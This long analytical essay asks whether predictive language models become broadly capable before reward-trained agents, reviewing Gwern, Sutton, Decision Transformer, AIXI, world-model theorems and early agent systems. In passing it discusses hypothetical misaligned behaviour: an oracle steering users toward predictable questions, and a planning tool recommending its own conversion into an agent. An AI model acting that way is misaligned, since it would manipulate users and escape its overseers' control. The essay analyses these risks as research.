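Gwern's other claim is a stronger objection to the idea that predictors will become generally capable before agents do. He argues that a system will learn more if it can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to study and which experiments to run.

In active learning, a system picks its own examples and can need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about a degree, and each test reveals only whether a sample melted at one temperature. The learner needs roughly a thousand tests if the temperatures are random, but ten are enough if it can test the middle of the remaining range each time. Gwern cites a theoretical result that, for toy problems like this one, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε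 to the order of log(1/ε).

Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, which makes it a tool, so the best agent should at least match the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that data can be hard to get. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but he considers it the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

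Many of the choices on Gwern's list don't require an agent, meaning a system that tries to achieve something in the world. Attention, for example, lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, and every GPT model learns to use it by ordinary gradient descent on log loss. Engineers choose the training data and the size of each training step. All of this improved predictors without making them agents.

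A predictor can read about past experiments and suggest new ones, but it can't do the physical work of running them, such as heating a material. So the strength of Gwern's claim about learning depends on how much of what a generally capable system needs to know has already been written down.

### Learning from experience

Some of the founders of modern reinforcement learning go further and treat reward as the source of intelligence. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argued this with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). To get as much food as possible, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding them. *Reward Is Enough* suggests that perception, memory, social understanding and even language could develop like this, as ways of getting reward in a rich enough environment.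 It gives no guarantee about how much experience this would take, so the hypothesis leaves open whether AI trained only to predict would become generally capable sooner.

Silver and Sutton made a more practical proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that learn over months or years, whereas today's models mostly handle short conversations. These agents would act directly on their surroundings and plan from their own experience, in ways that needn't resemble human reasoning. Their rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions. For example, a cake recipe would be scored by someone who had eaten the cake, rather than by someone guessing from the recipe how it would turn out.

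Sutton applied this to language models in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in 2025 as *Richard Sutton*. He argued that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He said it gets no feedback on whether its output was right, because without a goal there is no right output. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model how a user will respond and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer but denied that the answer was a prediction in any useful sense, because the model wouldn't change if the user responded differently. Patel pointed out that models do change course within a chain of thought when an approach to a maths problem is failing.

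Patel also suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton disagreed, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. For almost the same reason, janus thinks that pretraining doesn't reward steering. The two camps therefore agree about what pretraining rewards, but they define intelligence differently. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This definition, like Legg and Hutter's, favours agents from the start.

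Sutton's point about feedback is too strong as a description of pretraining, where the model gets a correct answer for every token. Some of those tokens also record what happened, such as a football score or the result of an experiment. His point works better as a warning about actions. Suppose doctors give an effective drug mainly to their sickest patients. The records will show more deaths among people who took it, and a model trained on them will correctly predict more deaths. A doctor who treated that prediction as advice would wrongly withhold the drug. An agent that could choose at random who received the drug would discover its real effect. So would a clinical trial, and a language model can be trained on the published results of many trials. The difficulty is therefore greatest where nobody has tried the action and recorded the result.

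By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), they focused on the fact that a language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that every agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep correcting them for whichever part of the world it is in. Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program that generates it describes a much smaller world than the real one. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could make training data for it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

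The interviewers answered that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing those simulations with real roads and fixing them, and he wants the agent to do that work. He didn't object to pretraining, saying "We can do as much pre-training as we want" as long as the model goes on learning afterwards. That narrows the disagreement considerably. Continual learning also doesn't require agency, since a weather model that updates its parameters after each day's weather learns continually without ever choosing an action.

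Updating a whole network on one new example tends to erase older knowledge, a problem for continual learning known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be fixed by giving every parameter its own learning rate, so that most barely change, and by continually adding new random units for new knowledge. Javed expects this to require training a new foundation model from scratch.

In April 2026 Silver raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence that learns from experience without imitating human data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reported that the company had no product and probably wouldn't have one for some time. The article also quoted Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, who thinks that models trained on human writing also pick up roughly normal human values,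 and that a system that learned only from reward would not. He suggested that the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised language models first.

### Pretraining on reward

Han, Pari and Agrawal at MIT and Gershman at Harvard tried to show experimentally that prediction teaches models to reason badly. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, which appeared at the conference ICML as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, gave six language models easy programming tasks in two obscure languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge program lies on a grid, and the computer can read it in any direction. The prompts contained the full rules and worked examples, so a model that understood sorting or factorials in general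 had what it needed. These are the percentages correct for two of the six:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word (10 examples given) | 13 | 65 |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0 | 95 |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0 | 1 |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word (10 examples given) | 100 | 93 |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge: factorial | 0 | 0 |

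All six could solve such tasks easily in Python. Han and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction lets a model rely on surface patterns. From examples like 5+3=8, it can learn that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. They also note that o1, the only one of the six with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did far better in Brainfuck.

Han and colleagues also worry that pretraining on human data leaves a model with habits that later reinforcement learning can't undo. AlphaGo learned from human games first and was later surpassed by AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself. To isolate that difference, they trained players on a small 9×9 Go board. The player that learned by reward alone won every game against one that had only imitated experts. It won 66 per cent of games against a player that had imitated experts and then practised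 with reward, and 92 per cent when that player was penalised more heavily for departing from its imitated style. The penalty seems to explain much of this advantage. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of player could reach the same optimal play. But they argue that language models need such a penalty, because without one the models start producing gibberish that scores well.

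Their test on a language model is less direct. They took a small pretrained model, Qwen 1.5B, and taught it to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored 93 per cent on new problems. When they first trained it on question-and-answer pairs without any working, it got every training problem right but scored only 80 per cent on new ones. This is a good reason to be careful about training on answers without working. But both versions started from the same predictive pretraining, so the test can't show that the pretraining did any harm.

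Their remedy has three parts:

- train a model to reason by reward from the start;
- begin with artificial tasks that use a small vocabulary, because random exploration among some 40,000 tokens would almost never hit on a good answer, and move to natural language later;
- keep knowledge in an external memory and give the reasoning network only a short stretch of text at a time, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

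They acknowledge that reinforcement learning from scratch might take too much compute, that the artificial tasks might not carry over to language, and that knowledge and reasoning might be impossible to separate.

Newer models have surpassed the programming results, but only when they can use tools. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11 per cent in any of the obscure languages, even with five attempts and error messages from the interpreter. A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave coding agents the same problems in four of those languages and let them keep files, run unlimited local tests and submit up to three solutions. GPT-5.4 at its highest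 reasoning setting rose from 6 to 98.8 per cent in Brainfuck and from 11 to 100 per cent in Befunge. The problems include computing factorials, which no model in Han and colleagues' test could do in Befunge.

The strongest agents often wrote and corrected Python programs that generated code in the obscure language, instead of writing that code by hand. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27. A written description of the strategy did not help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still solved 12. With a small library of helper code, Sonnet solved 64.

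These results count against Han and colleagues' idea that predictive pretraining traps a model permanently, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both began with it. They don't show that prediction is enough, since both models also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. If anything, the results support Gwern and Sutton on the value of acting, because the same model that failed at nearly everything when it had to write the code in a few attempts succeeded at nearly everything when it could try things and see what happened.

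### Whether small errors build up

Another argument is that errors compound when people use a predictor for long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004 per cent.

The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. The expert rarely makes bad mistakes, so the recordings don't show how to recover from one. Gwern gives an example from Go. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, and good players don't continue a ladder they are bound to lose. A network trained only on their games may respond absurdly when an opponent continues a losing ladder.

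In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how errors accumulate when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose the learner has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. On average, it will spend about half a step off course in a 10-step task and about two steps in a 20-step task. In their worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length, because a longer task gives the learner more chances to go wrong and more time to stay wrong. Their solution was to let the learner act during training and have the expert show it what to do in the situations it reached.

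LeCun has applied the same reasoning to language models in talks since 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that nobody could fix this without redesigning the models.

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. If a model notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Language models do recover, at least sometimes, as Patel pointed out to Sutton. If a model solves half its problems in attempts of 10,000 tokens, the formula implies that it makes a fatal mistake on only about one token in 14,000. Long answers need a very low rate of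 unrepaired errors, but this rate can fall as models improve.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra answered the original theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which the system learns only to predict the expert's next action. Ross and Bagnell had based their analysis on the learner's error rate at each step. Foster and his colleagues analysed a learner trained with log loss on whole demonstrations, as language models are. Log losses add up along a demonstration, so lowering the total makes the entire sequence more likely, and a longer demonstration gives the learner more steps to learn from. Foster and his colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward has a fixed limit and the expert's behaviour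 isn't too complicated for the learner to represent.

They proved that when an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, letting the learner act and consult the expert can't in general improve on plain prediction. This counts against the view that learners must act. Acting helps only with further assumptions about the kind of behaviour to be learned. But the result also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and it covers only how well a learner can match an expert, so it doesn't apply where there is no expert to copy.

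Compounding errors are therefore a practical problem for predictors, and a fairly serious one on long tasks, but they don't prove that prediction can't be enough. Reinforcement learning may be a more efficient way to teach a model to recover from its mistakes, but that is a weaker claim than LeCun's.

### What a capable agent has to know

Sutton and Patel disagreed about whether language models contain a model of the world. Part of the trouble is that researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. There is some evidence on each side. A small GPT trained on lists of Othello moves came to represent the board internally, according to *Transformer*. Another model predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but researchers found impossible routes in its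 internal map of the city.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate world model, whatever its design or training. They define a world model narrowly, as a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after any action in any state of the environment.

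The proof recovers the model by giving the agent choices. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. Someone tells the robot to push it 100 times and lets it choose what will count as success: the door opening at most 20 times, or more than 20 times. A competent robot will choose the second option. The person then raises the number to 30, 40 and so on, and somewhere around 70 the robot switches to the first option. The person can infer the probability that the door opens from the switching point, even if the robot contains nothing that looks like a prediction. Doing this for every state and action gives the whole model.

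If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered this way, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals in the tasks the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Suppose an event has a probability of one half and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle tasks with 101 sub-goals, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. With 1,001 sub-goals, it is off by at most 2.4. An agent that can handle longer tasks must therefore have learned more accurately how its environment works.

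The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see every state and get from any state to any other, and where the rules don't change. The real world has none of these properties. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly see, and shows that somewhat less general agents must also contain enough information for a model. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

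They also proved that the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, and the agent might not use it to plan.

People who think general capability needs an agent can cite this as support. An agent trained on enough varied goals will acquire a world model in training, so nobody has to build a predictor first. Richens and colleagues suggest that this explains how a wide range of mental abilities could arise from simple goal-directed behaviour, which is close to the thesis of *Reward Is Enough*.

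People who expect predictors to come first can also cite the theorem by Richens and colleagues, who conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. On that reading, training an agent includes the work of training a predictor, so a developer who stopped at the world model would have less to do. But the model in the theorem predicts the results of actions. A language model learns to predict text, and its knowledge of what actions lead to may be good in some areas and poor in others. The theorem also doesn't imply that a good predictor of text contains a model of the kind it describes, and even a perfect model of that kind would still need something to plan with it.

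Richens and colleagues hope to use the result for safety, by extracting a world model from a capable agent so that people can check the agent's plans. That could be valuable, but people would get a trustworthy predictor only after they had built the agent.

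## The view that a useful predictor soon becomes an agent

Both cases so far depend on the assumption that predictors and agents are different enough for one to be developed well before the other. Some people doubt this assumption because they think turning a good predictor into an agent takes very little work.

Gwern, whose essay on tool AIs predates large language models, took this position in a later online discussion. A reader had written that language models showed surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, and that alignment theorists hadn't predicted this. Gwern answered that the models showed a great deal of agency. They learned from data that agents had produced, so in his view pretraining is a form of behaviour cloning. The models write plans without being asked, and they can help control robots without further training. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening its models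 to outside developers, somebody connected one to a command line and tried to make the model run by itself.

The reader accepted that language models use the tools people give them, but saw no sign that the models want to change the world, since they respond to a prompt and then stop. Both could be right, because Gwern was talking about what a predictor can do once someone connects it to tools, while the reader was asking whether it has goals.

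There are four main ways to get action out of a predictor. To illustrate three of them, suppose a traveller wants to reach the railway station as quickly as possible. Cycling always takes 20 minutes. The bus takes 15 minutes in light traffic, which occurs on 40 per cent of mornings, and 40 minutes in heavy traffic.

### A loop with tools

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and puts it in a scaffold. The programmer Simon Willison defines a language-model agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop inside Codex, the company's programming agent. A similar loop could get the traveller to the station:

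1. The traveller types "Get me to the station as fast as you can". The software adds instructions and a list of tools, such as a traffic map and a bicycle-hire service, and sends everything to the model.
2. The model continues the text with a request to check the traffic map.
3. The software runs the check, adds the result ("heavy traffic") to the text and calls the model again.
4. The model writes a request to hire a bicycle, and the software books one.
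5. The model writes an ordinary message, such as "Your bicycle is outside the library". This ends the loop and returns control to the traveller.

The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. OpenAI notes that a programming agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. The loop also doesn't depend on a particular model. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the command-line version of Codex can work with models from other developers.

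A base model would probably need examples of tool requests in its prompt. The loop can't supply skills that the model lacks, and early products of this kind often failed. But the loop is a short program, so the first attempt at an agent was always likely to come soon after the first useful predictor.

### Asking for a result

A predictor can also choose actions if it has learned which actions came before which results. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network on records of past behaviour. Each step in a record had three entries: the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken. The network learned to predict the action from the entries before it. To use it, someone enters the total reward they want, and the network predicts the next action of an agent that went on to get that total.

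For the trip to the station, each minute could count as a reward of −1. In the records, a 20-minute bicycle journey would begin with −20, and a fast bus journey of 15 minutes with −15. If the traveller enters a target of −20, the network predicts getting on a bicycle. After five minutes, the software changes the target to −15 and has the network predict the next action. The network learned only what people did on journeys of various lengths, and training never rewarded it for reaching the station quickly.

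This method can do better than the behaviour it learned from. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks around a small graph and asked for the highest possible reward, it found the shortest paths. On simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is an expert's score, their model averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-Learning, a leading reinforcement learning method for recorded data, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. The model did about as well as Conservative Q-Learning on three of four Atari games, but on the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and Conservative Q-Learning scored 104.

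Most of these tasks involve little chance, so they hide a serious weakness that appears when outcomes depend on luck. A traveller in a hurry would ask the network for −15, meaning a 15-minute journey. Only bus passengers on mornings with light traffic have travelled that fast, so the network will always predict taking the bus, even though the bus takes 30 minutes on average. More data won't help, because the records of 15-minute journeys leave out every morning when the bus was slower.

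Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this with a game that had two gambles and one safe action, which always gave a reward of 1. When prompted for high rewards, a model kept gambling and averaged about zero. They then grouped the records so that luck didn't affect which group a record was in, and prompted the model for a group's average reward instead. With that change, the model always got 1. Applied to the journeys, this method would label every bus journey −30 and every bicycle journey −20, so a traveller who asked for the best available label would cycle.

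The total reward requested may also have little effect on what these models do. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several of them and found that it made almost no difference on one simulated running task. To fix this, they trained a second network to estimate how much reward each action would bring, and penalised the main model when a higher request led to an action with a lower estimate. Such estimates can make training unstable, and *Decision Titan* (2026) lists avoiding them as an advantage of the original method. So prediction alone can produce a working agent this way, but controlling it better has required some methods from reinforcement learning.

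### Searching through predictions

Another method uses the predictor to forecast the results of possible actions, and adds a planner that picks among them. The purest example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, describes prediction as guessing the future without influencing it. AIXI combines a universal predictor like Solomonoff's with a search over everything the agent could do. At step t it chooses the action

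yₜ = arg min Σ … min Σ (lₜ + … + lₙ) · ξ(x₁…xₙ | y₁…yₙ)

Here the y's are actions, the x's are observations and the l's are losses, which for the traveller are measured in minutes. The universal predictor supplies ξ, the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. The formula alternates between minimizing expected loss over the agent's possible actions and averaging over the observations that could follow.

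A planner working on the trip to the station would compare these expected times, assuming that it takes one minute to check the traffic:

| Plan | Light traffic (40%) | Heavy traffic (60%) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Cycle | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Check the traffic, then choose | 16 | 21 | 19 |

AIXI would check the traffic first. Checking takes a minute and gets nobody closer to the station, but the answer saves more time than that by improving the next choice. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it gathers information whenever it expects to benefit later.

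Nobody can run AIXI, and even an ordinary search over action sequences grows quickly. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to compare. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes a variant called Self-AIXI that avoids most of this search by predicting its own later actions. Genewein and colleagues take such results to mean that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, which suggests that a very good predictor would need only a small addition to become a very good agent.

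However, self-prediction can keep a planner from finding a better plan. Suppose the traveller's planner predicts that it will take the bus whatever the map says. Checking the map then appears to lead to a 31-minute journey, so it cycles without looking and never discovers the better plan. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI doesn't always end up choosing as AIXI would. The same is true if it searches a fixed number of steps ahead before relying on self-prediction.

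### When a model's own output counts as evidence

A more basic obstacle to using a predictor as an agent is that it can treat its own guesses as if an informed expert had made them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records that leave out this knowledge learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the model has to act, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

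The error can also persist after bad results. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. Beforehand, machine 3 had a 20 per cent chance of being the best.

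- If the model counts its own choice as evidence, the weight for machine 3 being best is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the weight for one of the others is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06. The chance that machine 3 is best rises to 33 per cent.
- If the model counts only the result, the weights are 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The chance falls to 8 per cent.

Counting its own choices as evidence makes the model more confident in a machine that has just failed to pay. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round games for this model and three for a model that counts only the results. The first model settled on a wrong machine in two of its games, while the second found the best machine in all three.

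Their proposed repair is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which statisticians write as do(a). If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, then

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Ordinary updating also multiplies by P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen that action. The repair removes this factor, so the model learns from the effects of its action but not from the fact that it chose that action.

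A network can learn to update like this if an expert helps during training. The network acts, and the expert shows what they would have done at that point, as in Ross and Bagnell's solution to compounding errors. The expert must know the hidden fact and be able to respond to the network's mistakes. Base models learn from recordings alone, and Ortega and colleagues had no general method for learning to update this way from such data.

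The same mistake can occur in ordinary text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a language model that writes "Maxwell" as a guess at a research paper's author. The guess is then part of the text, so the model treats it as evidence that Maxwell was the author when it predicts the next words. Asking for a specific result can also mislead a model. A traveller who asks for a 15-minute journey gets the actions of people who travelled in light traffic, whatever the traffic that morning.

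The problem is small when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact. In the tool loop, for example, the traffic map supplies what the model doesn't know. The problem is therefore most serious when a predictor works for a long time from text it wrote itself, with little outside information.

### Training the base model by reward

The fourth method changes the predictor itself by applying reinforcement learning to the base model's own attempts at a task. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) describe this as the deliberate way to turn a predictor into an agent. They think agents could also arise by accident, as simulacra.

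Training on its own actions can correct a predictor's mistakes about itself. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so when asked for a winning game, the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time.

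This is the right prediction about the players in the data, but the model would do better than them because, after a first diamond, it would always add two more and win. If developers retrain it repeatedly on its own winning games, the probability that it starts with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two-thirds and then to four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in games of limited length that end in a win or a loss, this process leads to the best possible strategy, provided the first model gives every action a nonzero probability.

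They also trained a small transformer to open a padlock with 15 switches, using records of experts who knew the full code. Five of the switches had a different setting each time, so the model couldn't learn them. After retraining on its own attempts, its false confidence that it had opened the lock fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. It opened about 17 per cent of the locks, up from 16 per cent before retraining. A model trained without the experts' records opened 0.05 per cent. In this small test, the model got nearly all its skill from learning to predict, and retraining mainly taught it to recognise when it had failed.

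These results support the view that a predictor needs only a little more training to become a competent agent. They also partly support Sutton and Gwern, since that training consists of acting and seeing what happens.

### Oracles and planning tools

Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could, in theory, be extremely capable without being an agent. But they consider a question-answering system in a persistent world to be an agent already, one that acts by producing text and has only a little control over events. Even if its only goal were to reduce future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the future easier to predict, for instance by steering users toward questions with predictable answers.

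This is compatible with janus's point that pretraining doesn't reward steering. The incentive to steer appears only if the system's answers affect what it later has to predict and its objective covers those later predictions. Developers could create that situation by continuing to train a finished model on its conversations.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies risks from AI, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a planning tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. When someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most intelligent of them. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan needn't say so openly. It could turn the tool into an agent through a long series of steps, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow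 its advice.

A commenter objected that a tool told to "do X and stop" wouldn't create an agent that never stops. The reply was that this instruction ends the tool's own work but doesn't limit what its plan can contain.

Armstrong's argument works better for a planner like AIXI than for a language model. A planner searches for the most effective plan, while a language model continues the request with a plan that somebody might have written. The language model may still suggest using an AI agent, since many people now write plans that include one, but a person then has to act on the suggestion.

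A long gap between predictors and agents might make agents more dangerous. If agents had improved gradually without strong predictors to consult, the first ones with harmful goals would probably have been poor at planning and forecasting. But an agent that can consult a strong predictor gets good plans and forecasts immediately. One writer called this a *planning overhang*, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which plenty of computing power already exists when someone finds a program that can use it. Raising a predictor's planning to human level would help such an agent more than it would help people, who can already plan that well. The writer concluded that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools.

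This conclusion assumes that people would gain little from the predictors in the meantime. LawZero hopes for the opposite, because a strong predictor could also help people judge what an agent proposes to do. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much time people have before the agents arrive. They won't have long if connecting a predictor to tools takes only weeks.

### Where an agent's goal is stored

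Even if people turn every useful predictor into an agent, how they do it can still matter. In a tool loop, the goal is a sentence in the prompt, and in an explicit planner it is a formula in the program. People can read, change or delete it, and switching off the loop leaves a model that only continues text. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, where nobody can simply look up what the model has learned to pursue, and those changes remain when someone puts the model into a different scaffold.

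The traveller could change "as fast as you can" to "as cheaply as you can", and a base model run in a loop would have no stored preference for speed. A model that developers had rewarded for fast journeys might keep choosing them after the change. So people who hope for a goal-free predictor can accept that agents will soon follow and still see an advantage in agents whose goals are written down.

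A written goal doesn't fully determine what an agent does, though, because the model still decides which steps to take, and it may write them as a character with aims that nobody put in the prompt. Most commercial agents also combine the two methods by running a model trained with rewards inside a loop. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far today's scaffolds do the planning that AIXI's design calls for, and how far models trained with rewards have learned to do it internally. The more of this planning happens inside the model, the less people can learn about an agent's goals by reading its prompt.

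## Which kind of system became broadly capable first

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Language models at the time could barely stay on topic for a paragraph. By December 2026, the most capable systems are language models that work as agents, so anyone can check the claim that predictors become broadly capable first against ten years of real systems.

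### Agents trained largely by reward

AlphaGo started out as a predictor. DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it guessed the next move correctly 57 per cent of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from winning and losing. DeepMind also added a search through possible moves and a second network to judge positions. The finished system could play a match game lasting several hours without help, but it could only play Go. Its successor AlphaZero also mastered chess and shogi, with a separate network for each game.

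OpenAI Five learned the computer game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight each other, without seeing any human games. It played itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years over ten months, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. It made about 20,000 decisions in each match, which takes about 45 minutes. It could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, needed to start from human games. It first learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. After this stage alone, it ranked above 84 per cent of active players. It then played against other versions of itself for about 60,000 years of game time, and by late 2019 it ranked above 99.8 per cent. DeepMind therefore trained both AlphaGo and AlphaStar in the order developers now use for language models, with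 prediction first and reward afterwards.

In 2021 DeepMind tried to make agents trained on reward more general by varying their tasks. It used XLand, a simulated 3D world where software generates new landscapes and new goals, such as bringing one coloured object next to another. Each agent in the final generation practised 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion steps. The agents then made at least some progress on nearly all the tasks DeepMind had held back from training, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag. A 2023 successor called AdA could work out an unfamiliar XLand task over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its parameters. All these agents generalised only to tasks of the same kind, in which they moved around and handled simple objects for a few minutes.

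DreamerV3, also from 2023, is broad in a different sense because a single algorithm with fixed settings learned more than 150 tasks, including playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, a task that takes a long chain of steps within a half-hour episode. However, each task needed a new network trained from scratch, so each agent learned only one task. DreamerV3 also learns to predict its environment and practises inside those predictions, so part of its success comes from prediction.

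### Predictors trained on text

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on the text of about eight million web pages, could be used for almost any written task but did most of them badly. It summarised an article when "TL;DR:" was added at the end, but the summaries were hardly better than sentences picked at random from the article. It answered about 4 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly.

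GPT-3, a year later, had more than 100 times as many parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, tested it on dozens of tasks by putting a description and some worked examples in the prompt. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it had to pick up each task from the text. Adding examples to the prompt raised its score from 77 to 100 per cent on two-digit addition and from 34 to 80 per cent on three-digit addition. It answered 71 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, slightly more than a system that was tuned for the test and could search Wikipedia. It scored 65 per cent on SAT analogy questions, compared with 57 per cent for the average college applicant. Readers could tell its short news articles from real ones only 52 per cent of the time.

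GPT-3 also failed some easy tests. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it got only about one in ten five-digit additions right. Even so, no agent trained mainly by reward had anything like its range. Computing power doesn't seem to explain the difference. By OpenAI's figures, training GPT-3 took nearly five times as much computation as training OpenAI Five, which is a small difference compared with that between playing one computer game, Dota, and covering most of the subjects people write about. The training material probably matters more, since Dota contains no chemistry or law. The comparison therefore favours learning from text, but it is weaker evidence on whether reward could produce breadth in an equally rich environment.

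The best evidence about a pure predictor comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives results for both the base model and the finished assistant. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Human specialists would score an estimated 90 per cent. The base model also solved 67 per cent of a set of short programming problems. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and school exams, it averaged 73.7 per cent and the assistant averaged 74.0.

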